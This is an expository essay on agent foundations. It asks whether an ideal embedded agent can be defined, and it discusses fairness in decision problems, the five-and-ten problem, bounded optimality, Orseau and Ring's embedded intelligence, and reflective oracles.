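AIXI's failures might mean only that Hutter chose the wrong ideal. There are also arguments for the stronger claim that embedded agents have no ideal at all, under any definition. These arguments are based on worlds that penalise particular designs, the difficulty of working out what would happen if one acted differently, and the time and computation used in deciding how long to think.

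### Worlds that penalise one design

Suppose there are two robot designs, A and B, and two rooms, each with a scanner that reads the program of any robot that enters. The owner of the first room pays 10 to every robot except those of design A, and the owner of the second pays 10 to every robot except those of design B.

| | Room whose owner dislikes A | Room whose owner dislikes B |
|---|---|---|
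| Design A earns | 0 | 10 |
| Design B earns | 10 | 0 |

Each design does better than the other in one of the two rooms. Similarly, for any program *p*, there is a possible world where a scanner compares each agent's program with *p* and withholds payment if they match. Every other program earns more than *p* there, so no program is best in every world.

Under dualism, too, no policy is best in every environment, because the dust may be on the left in one room and on the right in another. But a dualistic agent that knew its environment exactly could follow the best policy for that environment. Design A earns nothing in the first room even if it knows all about the scanner, because its actions don't affect the payment. AIXI's framework cannot describe such a room or the heat-sensitive box of prizes.

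A design can still be best on average. If a robot has a 70 per cent chance of entering the room whose owner dislikes A, design A averages 3 and design B averages 7. At 30 per cent the averages swap, so the ideal design in this sense depends on how likely each world is, much as AIXI depends on the choice of universal machine.

### Fair problems

A natural reply is that the scanner makes the problem unfair, and that a good theory should only have to succeed where an agent's payoff depends on what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) develop this reply in *Functional Decision Theory*, where they also defend their own theory. On that theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs, including inside other people's predictions.

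Their standard example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has put a million dollars in an opaque box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is in them. Agents who do so average 11,000 dollars, while agents who take only the opaque box average 990,000.

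Some causal theorists complain that the predictor punishes rational agents. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she responds only to what agents do, whatever their reasons. They admit that someone could pay a million dollars only to followers of a rival theory, and that no decision theory is safe from this. So they claim only that their theory appears to do better than causal and evidential decision theory in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. The wiki page *fair problem class* describes an unfair problem, in which an agent earns 10 dollars for choosing X over Y only if it did so because X comes first in the alphabet.

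To make this exact, write π<sub>*p*</sub> for the policy that program *p* carries out and *u<sub>W</sub>*(*p*) for what *p* earns in world *W*. Then *W* is fair if, for all programs *p* and *q*,

$$\pi_p = \pi_q \;\Longrightarrow\; u_W(p) = u_W(q)$$

The rooms with scanners fail this test because rewriting one line of design A's program could prevent the penalty without changing anything the robot does.

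But fairness in this sense does not guarantee that a best theory exists. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes a problem that can be constructed for any decision theory, here called XDT. The agent may take only one of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and it is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem and holds $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows all this.

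If XDT recommends the transparent box, its followers get 1,000 dollars, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets 2,000. If XDT recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets 1,000. If XDT permits either, the opaque box is empty, so an agent who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as XDT's followers and may do better. Whoever fills the boxes has to work out what XDT recommends but needn't know which theory the agent follows. The problem is fair because two agents who take the same box get the same amount.

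One could reply that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. Skalse finds this plausible but notes that, oddly, the right choice would then depend on which theory one follows, since an agent who follows a rival theory, takes the opaque box and leaves with 2,000 dollars has surely not chosen wrongly either.

Another reply is that the two agents face different problems. The boxes are identical for both, but an agent that knows it follows XDT can predict its own choice, so its beliefs differ from the other agent's. Skalse points out that this reply would also rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem, where agents that know their own theories can infer different things about the opaque box.

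Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case, in which an agent loses if it does the same thing as a copy of itself. They would compare its result with what a rival earns in the corresponding game against the rival's own copy. By this comparison, a theory that recommends the transparent box would do no worse than any rival in Skalse's problem, since no theory's followers can get more than 1,000 dollars in the version built around that theory. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to find the corresponding game in general, and they leave open whether anyone can define fairness satisfactorily.

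### Fairness when running time and heat matter

The definition of fairness also depends on what counts as behaviour. Suppose the vacuum robot can use either of two route planners that always choose the same routes. One computes for 1 second per route and the other for 9, and a thermostat cuts the power after 5 seconds of continuous computing. The robot collects dust with the fast planner but none with the slow one, even though the two programs have the same policy. The problem is therefore unfair if behaviour means only the policy. A chess game with a clock is unfair for the same reason, and so is the box of prizes that Soares protects with a thermometer. A theory that excludes all such cases leaves out much of what makes embedded agents different from dualistic ones.

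If running time and heat count as behaviour, the thermostat is fair, because programs that choose the same routes with the same timing and heat get the same result. But so is a room whose owner refuses to pay any robot that computes for between 8.99 and 9.01 seconds, and a rule like that can pick out one design almost as well as a scanner can. If the electrical state of the memory also counts, even the scanner is fair, because that state includes the stored program.

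Most people would want to count the thermostat problem as fair and the scanner problem as unfair. The difference seems to be that the thermostat protects the wiring, whereas the scanner's owner has a grudge against one design. But Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a mathematical definition of fairness, not one that depends on people's reasons for building a device. A definition of fairness also has to specify which physical effects of a computation count as the agent's conduct, so it assumes part of the distinction between agent and world that a theory of embedded agency has to explain. The alternative is to judge designs by the problems they are likely to meet, where thermostats are common and grudges are rare. This requires probabilities for the problems but no definition of fairness.

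### An agent that takes 5 dollars instead of 10

An embedded agent can also fail where nobody penalises it. Suppose an agent must take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes the 5 through valid reasoning. It has its own source code and the code of its world, which pays it the value of the bill it takes. It spends a fixed time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

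Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof short enough for the agent to find. Then the agent finds it and takes 5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the world pays 5.
3. The second half is true as well. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take 10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can itself prove this, by repeating steps 1 to 3.
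5. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So P is provable, and an agent that searches for long enough takes 5.

P is true only because the agent doesn't take 10, which makes any statement of the form "if this agent takes 10, then X" true. The agent needed a counterfactual, a statement about what *would* happen if it took 10. Experience won't correct the agent, because it never takes 10.

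The result depends partly on the rule that the agent takes 10 unless it finds a proof against doing so. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for proofs of what both actions pay, starting with the shortest, and takes the action that pays more according to the first proof it finds. In a world this simple, it finds the sensible proof first and takes 10. But misleading proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer as the world becomes harder to predict, so in a complicated world the agent may find a misleading proof first.

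One repair is to have the agent search through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest and take the first action that provably leads to the payoff it is considering. Misleading proofs then do no harm, because the agent takes the action that the proof is about. If it could prove "if I take 5, I get 10", it would take 5 and get 5, so its proof system would have proved something false. The repair assumes that the system proves only truths, that it can work out the best action's payoff, and that the search can take as long as necessary. In a formal version of this setting, every provably fair problem has a finite set of true axioms that lets the agent get the best payoff. No single version of the agent gets the best payoff in all of these problems, because each version fails on some problem like Skalse's.

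Predictors cause further trouble for agents of this kind. Suppose an agent is paid in one world if a certain proof system can prove that it turns left there, and in another if the system can prove that it turns right there. An agent that always turns left wins in the first world, and one that always turns right wins in the second, but no agent whose choices depend only on what the system can prove wins in both. To win in both, the system would have to prove that the agent turns left in the first world and right in the second. This would also prove the system consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove everything, and the agent would then do the same thing in both worlds. But Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

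Another repair keeps the agent slightly unsure of its own choice, for instance by allowing for hardware faults. This has the same weakness illustrated earlier by the robot's left turn. Yudkowsky and Soares give a numerical example in which an agent can take 1 dollar or 100 dollars. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses its choice, and it must then pay 1,000 dollars for a medical check. An evidential agent that expects to take the 1 dollar associates taking the 100 dollars with a cosmic ray and a net loss of 900 dollars, so it takes the 1 dollar.

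Designers can instead make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. This gives it real evidence, provided that similar choices recur and no trial is fatal. The action must also have the same effects when the agent tries it as an experiment as when the agent does it routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. An unpredictable one-off theft might go unpunished, but this would be misleading evidence about a policy of stealing, because an applicant who steals routinely will not get the job.

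An agent using functional decision theory considers what would follow if its decision function had a different output. That output is a mathematical fact, so the agent has to suppose something mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the causal theorist's counterfactuals to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum is still 7,336. Their own agent has to be given a graph of what depends on its decision function. *On Functional Decision Theory* points out that these suppositions extend beyond the present choice. If the theory recommended taking both boxes, it would have recommended this to every agent who has ever followed it. Demski and Garrabrant list this kind of reasoning among the open problems.

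Readers find it obvious that the agent should take 10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because whoever writes down the problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can try out different agents in its place. From this outside view, the best program is one that simply takes 10, so the five-and-ten problem is no evidence against the existence of a best design. The difficulty is specifying how such a design should reason about actions it will not take.

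### Deciding how long to think

AIXI is defined as having unlimited computing power, so it never has to decide whether a calculation is worth making, but an agent with limited computing power does. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) describes the regress that follows. Suppose someone has to decide how much to save this year. A fuller description of the problem would include the methods they could use to decide, an even fuller one would include the ways of choosing a method, and so on without end.

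Suppose a vacuum robot's usual route collects 20 grams of dust. Planning a new route uses battery power worth 2 grams and collects 5 more grams in half of all rooms, but no more in the rest, so always planning averages 20 + 2.5 − 2 = 20.5 grams. The robot can first check whether planning would help, which uses power worth 0.5 grams. Checking first averages 20 − 0.5 + ½(5 − 2) = 21 grams. An engineer with these figures can see that checking first is the best rule, but a robot that has to discover this for itself uses power to do so. If that power is worth more than 1 gram, the robot would have done better to take the usual route without thinking. *Agent Design Space*, from an AI textbook, has an example in which any calculation longer than 4.3 units of time leaves the agent worse off than its first guess would.

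In 1991 the economist Barton Lipman proposed a way to complete the series. As Thorstad explains, the enlarged problems converge, typically after uncountably many steps, to a limit that contains every option for acting and every option for deliberating. The best option in the limit then determines what is rational at every level below it, so the regress does not prevent an exact definition of the ideal. Thorstad worries that solving each further level takes much more effort and soon brings little benefit, so the limit has little to do with the problems real agents face.

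Thorstad also objects to judging actions by the method that produced them. Suppose a traveller books the first three-star hotel room that costs less than 150 dollars, lies within five miles and includes breakfast. This saves effort, but the traveller might miss an excellent room for 100 dollars because it is six miles away. If the method was rational, the approach based on the limit counts the booking as rational too, yet the traveller would probably change it on learning about the better room. The philosopher Jon Elster answered the regress by proposing to stop at some level and accept what is good enough. Thorstad replies that stopping doesn't guarantee a good enough result, and that deciding what counts as good enough also takes thought.

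His own proposal is to judge each level separately, by whether the agent chose the best option at that level. The booking was irrational because a better room was available, but the method was rational because a longer search would not have been worth it. Each level poses an ordinary decision problem, so the agent doesn't need to solve them all at once. Agents may face only the first few levels, and at a very high level the best choice may be not to deliberate at all.

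This gives an exact standard for each level but does not combine the verdicts into a ranking of agents. The levels are also harder to separate for the robot. Thorstad says the costs of deliberating affect the value of a decision procedure but not the value of a hotel booking. But if planning a route overheats the robot's computer and cuts the power, the robot can no longer follow the route it chose.

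An agent can also learn how much to think without deliberating about it. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) gave learning agents extra actions that change how often they process observations and compute new actions, and included a penalty for computation in the reward. The agents learned from experience to adjust their use of computation. This ends the regress in practice, because the designers choose a fixed learning rule and the size of the penalty, so the agent never has to choose them.

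### Best agents and exact conditions

Of these arguments, only the one from penalties shows that no agent design is best in the sense of doing at least as well as every rival in every world. Skalse's boxes extend that result to fair worlds. When the set of programs is finite, at least one program still has the highest average performance across worlds, and at least one still ranks first among the programs that a given machine can run.

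Penalties are less of a problem for a rationality criterion. If the robot expects to earn nothing in the room whose owner dislikes it, and earns nothing, it has not necessarily made a mistake. Other agents lose money they could have kept. In an example that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, an honest and perfect predictor sends a homeowner a letter asking for 1,000 dollars. The predictor sends the letter only if the house has no termites and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner will not pay. An evidential agent pays because paying is a sign that there are no termites, although it has no effect on whether there are any. This payment can count as irrational under a criterion that does not require the agent to do best in every world.

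But condemning it requires the claim that paying makes no difference, which is a counterfactual. The five-and-ten problem therefore threatens many criteria as well as many ideals. The agent that takes 5 meets an exact condition, since it takes the action that it can prove pays more, if "if" is read in the logician's sense. With a poorly chosen counterfactual, a criterion may even be impossible to meet. In the Death in Damascus problem, a man can stay in Damascus or pay 1,000 dollars to flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to whichever city he will choose. Suppose a criterion requires that, once he has decided, he should not prefer the other city while Death's location stays fixed. Neither choice meets it, because he would survive in whichever city he didn't choose. Under functional decision theory, he should stay and save the 1,000 dollars.

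No finite agent could satisfy a criterion that requires it to justify each piece of deliberation with another, because the regress would never end. A criterion can avoid this regress if someone else applies it to the agent's choices, or if it constrains the agent only in the long run.

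## Defining the ideal as the best program for a given machine

A designer who picks an agent's program before the agent starts running can avoid the regress of deliberation, because the designer's thinking uses none of the agent's time or computation. Two definitions of the ideal agent use this approach. Both apply to whole programs, and the optimal program is the one that would get the best results, whatever kind of reasoning it does.

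### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian settled on their definition, bounded optimality, after rejecting two ways of relaxing perfect rationality. Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually reach the choice that was best when it started thinking. A chess program could meet that standard and still take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long over a move. Metalevel rationality requires the best combination of calculation and action for each decision, but finding that combination also takes time and is often harder than the original decision.

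Bounded optimality starts from a machine *M* and the finite set 𝓛<sub>*M*</sub> of programs it can run. The designer also specifies a set of environments, a probability *p*(*E*) for each environment *E*, and a utility for everything that might happen there. The optimal program is

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \,\in\, \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{E} p(E)\, U(l, M, E)$$

where *U*(*l*, *M*, *E*) is the utility of what happens when *M* runs program *l* in *E*. Speed matters because the environment doesn't wait. If the program has not reached a decision in time, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and nobody knows which of them would do best at tournament chess.

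One can work out the answers to smaller problems. Suppose a machine sorts letters by reading handwritten postcodes, and a correct reading is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Program A takes 1 step and is right 70 per cent of the time, while program B takes 5 steps and is right 95 per cent of the time. If each step subtracts *c* from this value, A is worth 0.70 − *c* and B 0.95 − 5*c*.

| Cost of each step | Value of A | Value of B |
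|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

B scores higher when the time penalty is below 0.0625 per step, and A scores higher when it is above that. A standard that ignored running time would always choose B. Russell and Subramanian proved that when every step carries the same penalty, a machine that runs ready-made procedures in sequence can do no better than to run only the one with the highest accuracy minus total time penalty.

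The best program changes when the time available is uncertain. Suppose that steps carry no penalty but the next letter arrives at a random moment within ten steps, and the machine must then use the best reading it has finished. A alone is worth 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, and B alone is worth 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Running A and then B gives A's reading if the letter arrives between steps 1 and 6, and B's if it arrives later, which is worth 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.73. Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorting machine with 40 networks of different speeds to choose from. At the best rate of feeding letters, the optimal sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. They suggest that an agent with limited resources should have a range of default behaviours, from crude to sophisticated, so the definition can lead to advice that a designer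 might not have thought of.

### An agent that its world computes

In bounded optimality, the machine still sits outside the environment, which receives only the agent's actions. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, moved it inside in two stages. They first let the environment read and overwrite the agent's memory, including its program, while an outside device went on running the program. They then removed the outside device, so that the environment runs the program too. Their final definition is

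$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here π<sub>1</sub> is the string of bits the designer writes into the agent's memory at the start, and π<sub>*t*</sub> is the string in memory at time *t*, after the environment has run the program and perhaps altered it, so π is not a fixed policy. Π is the set of all such strings. The sequence π<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> contains the strings before time *t*, and π<sub>1:*t*</sub> also includes the one at time *t*.

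The distribution ρ gives the probability of each next state of the memory, based on the designer's beliefs about the world, including how the world computes the agent. The utility *u* assigns the history so far a score from 0 to 1, and γ<sub>*t*</sub> is the weight of time *t*. These weights add up to 1, which keeps the total finite. The value of a history is the expected sum of the next weighted score and the value of continuing from there, so *V* appears on both sides. *V*(π<sub>1</sub>) is therefore the expected weighted total over the agent's whole future, given its initial program.

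The remaining symbol, *l̃*, is the greatest number of bits the designer is willing to write. Without this limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, since the agent may grow later. The formula needs no time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. Orseau and Ring also allow π<sub>*t*</sub> to cover the whole environment after the start, so *u* can depend on the dust in the room as well as the bits in the robot's computer.

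This formula has a single max, over initial programs, whereas AIXI's has one for every cycle. Once the initial program is chosen, the world runs with no further maximization. Orseau and Ring therefore write that only whoever defines the initial program exercises genuine choice.

They illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. If *l̃* is 10,000, the designer can set the cells in a square of 100 by 100, and the cells around it may start in any state. The utility is 1 while a certain pattern inside the square, the agent's "heart", stays intact, and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The optimal agent is the initial square whose heart survives longest on average. It might have to detect gliders and react to them cleverly, and it might drift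 out of its original square.

The definition also covers the heat-sensitive box of prizes, because the thermometer is part of the world that ρ describes. And it avoids the problem with the 5-dollar and 10-dollar bills, because the designer compares different programs from outside.

### The designer's point of view

In MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, Demski and Garrabrant object that the approach defines intelligence through a kind of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. Emmy cannot leave her universe to do this. They want a theory she can use to form beliefs from inside it, just as Alexei can use Bayesian probability to form his.

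Orseau and Ring's formula contains no such rule. A program might score highest because it reasons carefully, or because it is a list of fixed responses that happens to suit ρ. An embedded agent that calculates the effects of its actions also has to consider the effects of the calculation. Orseau and Ring say they avoid this self-reference problem by scoring every candidate and taking the best. The winner will handle self-reference as well as it needs to for the highest score, but the definition does not specify how.

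Soares makes a related complaint. He grants that Orseau and Ring describe the problem people face when they build an embedded agent, but he thinks their definition does little to explain how an agent should learn about the world that computes it, because the designer must already have put their beliefs about the world into ρ. He also observes that if predictors are tested in only one environment, the best ones have that environment built in. Similarly, if ρ assigns probability 1 to all the dust being under the sofa, the optimal robot drives there without looking. If ρ spreads its probability over many kinds of room, the optimal robot probably has to search. Whether the ideal agent learns at all thus depends on ρ, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

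Real designers live in the world too, as Orseau and Ring point out, and this complicates their position. Suppose that careful owners tend to install thorough but slow programs and to keep their rooms cool. Installing the thorough program is then evidence of a cool room, where the computer is less likely to overheat, but it doesn't cool the room. Someone has to decide whether ρ should count this evidence. This is the same choice between evidential and causal reasoning that the robot faced with its clogged fan, now applied to scoring programs.

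*what makes a theory of intelligence useful* makes the more practical criticism that Orseau and Ring's theory does not seem to have inspired any algorithms. It also argues that there is no reason to expect the best initial bits to be the same on different universal machines, and that the best agent in the Game of Life is probably different again. The essay extends the criticism to Russell's framework, since the best program for one computer may not even run on another with a different operating system. Evolving programs inside a physics simulator comes fairly close to searching for Orseau and Ring's optimum, but no simulator matches the real world exactly, and such methods have fallen well behind others. According to the essay, theories of this kind should still sometimes help designers, as an extreme case to think with.

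### What a designer can find out

One reply is that every ideal depends on some prior. AIXI's behaviour depends on one, and Soares says that in Solomonoff's prediction problem, the distribution determines which predictors count as good. So it would be inconsistent to accept AIXI as an exact ideal but reject Orseau and Ring's ideal because someone has to choose ρ.

However, the reply does not show that the two choices are equally hard. AIXI's prior only has to cover what happens between the actions and the percepts, whereas ρ also has to describe what the world does with the agent's program. If ρ were a universal prior with no further information, the designer would be writing a program for a computer without knowing how that computer works. For an earlier version of their definition, Orseau and Ring suggest a universal distribution biased by all relevant human knowledge. That is sensible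 advice, but it assumes much of the learning that Soares wanted a theory to explain.

Bounded optimality has a better answer, because Russell and Subramanian found ways to relax it that need less information. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal if giving it a machine *k* times faster is enough to make up for its shortcomings in all sufficiently complex environments. Write *V*\*(*l*, *M*, *n*) for its worst result in any environment of complexity *n*. There must be a speed-up *k* and a threshold *n*<sub>0</sub> such that, for every rival *l*′ and every *n* above *n*<sub>0</sub>,

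$$V^{*}(l, kM, n) \;\ge\; V^{*}(l', M, n)$$

This version needs no probabilities for the environments. It also generalises a standard idea in computer science, where a sorting method counts as optimal if no other method is faster by more than a constant factor on long lists.

Russell and Subramanian used it to construct a program that handles any deadline. The program runs the best procedure for a very short deadline, then the best for a deadline twice as long, and so on, keeping the best result so far. For the letter sorter, the best procedures for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps are A, A, A and B, which take 8 steps in all. On a machine four times as fast, A's first reading is ready after a quarter of an old step and B's after two old steps. On the old machine, no program can have A's reading before step 1 or B's before step 5, so the faster machine is never behind, whenever the next letter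 arrives. A factor of four is always enough if each procedure in the series is the best for its deadline, because repeating the shorter runs at most doubles the total time, and rounding a deadline up to the next one in the series at most doubles it again.

The designer can thus ignore the pattern of deadlines with only a known and modest penalty. When delay instead reduces the value of the result at a steady rate, the program also needs a target quality at which to stop, and the right target depends on that rate.

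Data can replace some of the designer's other assumptions. Suppose a learning algorithm finds procedures whose accuracy is within ε of the best of their kind, and estimates their accuracy to within ε<sub>*q*</sub>. Then with high probability, the sequence built from them falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2ε<sub>*q*</sub>. With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04. But the learning algorithm runs outside the agent, and each letter must be a fresh draw from one fixed source. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that what an agent learns may change the situations it meets later, and that little was known about such cases.

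Choosing among limited programs can reverse a conclusion about unlimited agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they play a fixed number of rounds, betrayal is the only equilibrium for players with unlimited reasoning. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine whose memory is small enough compared with the number of rounds.

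These results answer the objection that defining the ideal by its performance is uninformative, but they apply only to narrow classes of problems. In a wide class, the worst-case standard can fail to distinguish between programs. If the environments include a scanner for every program that *M* can run, every program's worst result is zero, so all of them are optimal. The results also cover only how to divide time among procedures already supplied or trained, whereas Demski and Garrabrant asked for an account of how the robot should revise its beliefs about the room and what it should infer from its own actions.

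### The four questions for both definitions

A program is bounded optimal if it has the highest expected utility of any program that *M* can run. Orseau and Ring define the ideal agent as an initial string with the highest expected utility of any string of at most *l̃* bits. Both definitions are exact, so optimality can be defined exactly for embedded agents. But they only pick out a maximum, as "the fittest organism, averaged over weighted habitats" does. A realist who wants more than that has to show that the best programs have something in common across machines and worlds.

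An agent inside the world can meet either condition, though it cannot meet AIXI's, because every candidate is something that the machine or the world can run. The agent may be unable to tell that it has met the condition. Orseau and Ring note that one version of their definition is uncomputable even though the agent it picks out is computable.

Both definitions leave a great deal for someone to choose. Bounded optimality requires a machine, a class of environments with probabilities, and a utility function. Orseau and Ring's definition requires ρ, the utility, the weights γ and the length limit. These choices determine the agent's program unless several programs tie, and tied programs may behave quite differently.

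Bounded optimality, like AIXI, separates the agent from the world, but it also accounts for when each action reaches the world. It can represent a deadline, but not a thermostat that reacts to the heat of the agent's computation independently of its actions and their timing. Orseau and Ring need a boundary only at the first moment, when the designer fills a reserved part of the world, such as the square in the Game of Life. Reserving that part lets them avoid the question of what it means for a world to contain a given algorithm, which Soares considers open. They also keep the designer outside the world, where the designer compares all the candidates before any of them runs.

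## AIXI-style agents whose hypotheses include agents like themselves

Orseau and Ring put the agent inside the world but left its designer outside. Another approach keeps AIXI's Bayesian reasoning but expands its hypothesis class to include worlds containing agents that reason this way. An agent could then learn about the world it is part of, which is what Demski and Garrabrant wanted for Emmy. But AIXI needs more computing power than any of the worlds it considers, so none of them can contain it.

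### The computability gap

The probabilities of Solomonoff's predictor are lower semicomputable, because a program can approach them from below by running more and more candidate programs for longer and longer. The predictor's hypotheses include every source of data with lower semicomputable probabilities, so the predictor is one of its own hypotheses.

AIXI also has to choose an action. Suppose that after a long calculation the vacuum robot's estimates are 4.1 grams for turning left and 4.0 grams for turning right. Either estimate may still rise, and the robot can't tell when the calculation has finished, so it cannot be sure which action is better. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so an environment containing another AIXI agent falls outside AIXI's hypothesis class. If two AIXI robots share a room, neither has a true hypothesis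 about the room.

Giving the robots more powerful computers does not solve the problem. If both could consult a halting oracle, which reveals whether any ordinary program will ever stop, each could predict every ordinary program. But neither could, in general, predict the other, because the other also consults the oracle.

The economist Ken Binmore argued that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal when players try to predict each other, as Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) report in *Reflective Oracles*. In his argument, a machine that knows its opponent's design can predict the opponent perfectly, but not while also playing the game. If two machines each try to run the other's program, neither ever finishes. This argument against realism about rationality doesn't depend on limited computing power.

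### Learning to predict an opponent who is also learning

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that a grain of truth is enough for learning in many games. Players' beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. If such players repeat a known game forever, see each other's moves, and maximise expected reward given their beliefs, their play eventually comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

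It is hard to find a class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that same class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class that does so for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One strategy has no set round and cooperates until the opponent defects. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, the best reply is also in the class, because it is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon and then defect forever.

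The class stops working if it also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. A player who has defected and seen the opponent defect in return may want to cooperate for one round to find out whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, but no strategy in the class does this. Adding the missing strategy doesn't solve the problem, because the other player's best reply may then change to one that is also missing. The class has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best agents for beliefs about its own members.

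In 1997 John Nachbar proved that several reasonable requirements for such a class conflict. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise his result. In certain repeated games, no class of strategies can meet all four of these conditions:

- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- The class still contains a strategy after simple changes to it, such as swapping the names of the actions.
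- For every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic strategy whose every move the randomising strategy also makes with more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

Matching pennies is an example. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the faces agree, and the evader wins it if they differ. Suppose the matcher follows a deterministic strategy. Swapping heads and tails in its output gives a strategy that shows the opposite face in every round. By the second condition, this swapped strategy is in the class, so the evader might be using it. The matcher would then lose every round, although it could win by predicting the evader's face and showing the same one. So the matcher either fails to learn to predict the evader or fails to act on what it has learned. The third condition extends the argument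 to matchers that randomise.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the endless loop with a reflective oracle. It takes a program *M*, which may flip coins, and a probability *p*, and answers whether *M* outputs 1 with a probability above *p*. The program may itself consult the oracle. With *O*(*M*, *p*) = 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rules are

$$P(M^{O}=1) > p \;\Longrightarrow\; O(M,p)=1 \qquad\qquad P(M^{O}=1) < p \;\Longrightarrow\; O(M,p)=0$$

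where *M<sup>O</sup>* is the program running with access to the oracle. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. The rules as written cover programs that are certain to stop and output 0 or 1. If a program might run forever, the oracle may divide the missing probability between the two outputs.

The oracle needs to randomise because some programs make any fixed answer wrong. Suppose a program *L* queries the oracle about whether *L* outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *x*, then *L* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* were above 1/2, *L* would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer no, making *x* 0. If *x* were below 1/2, *L* would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to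 answer yes, making *x* 1. The only consistent value is *x* = 1/2, because *L* then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the rules allow a random answer.

A theorem by Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that consistent answers exist for all programs at once. For *L*, one can plot each guess for *x* against the answers the rules would then allow. The rules allow only 1 if the guess is below 1/2, only 0 if it is above 1/2, and anything from 0 to 1 if it is exactly 1/2. The graph is a downward step with a vertical line in the middle, so it must cross the diagonal, where the guess is one of the allowed answers. If the oracle could not randomise, the vertical line would be missing and the graph would not meet the diagonal.

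Kakutani's theorem generalises this picture. Suppose the possible guesses form a bounded region that includes its edges and has no holes or dents, and the allowed answers to each guess form a non-empty region of the same kind. If the graph of guesses and their allowed answers also includes its limit points, then at least one guess is among its own allowed answers. For the oracle, a guess specifies an answer probability for every possible question and an output probability for every program, so the proof uses Ky Fan's extension of the theorem to infinitely many dimensions. The proof shows that an oracle exists but not how to find one.

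### Matching pennies with the oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build agents. For each action, an agent has a description of what the world would do if it took that action, and the description may include other agents that consult the same oracle. Write *u*(*a*) for the expected utility of action *a* on a scale from 0 to 1. To choose between actions 0 and 1, the agent asks the oracle whether a certain program *E* outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, where

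$$P(E=1) = \frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}$$

This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent takes the oracle's answer as its action. The agent never has to run *E*, so it never gets stuck simulating an opponent that is simulating it.

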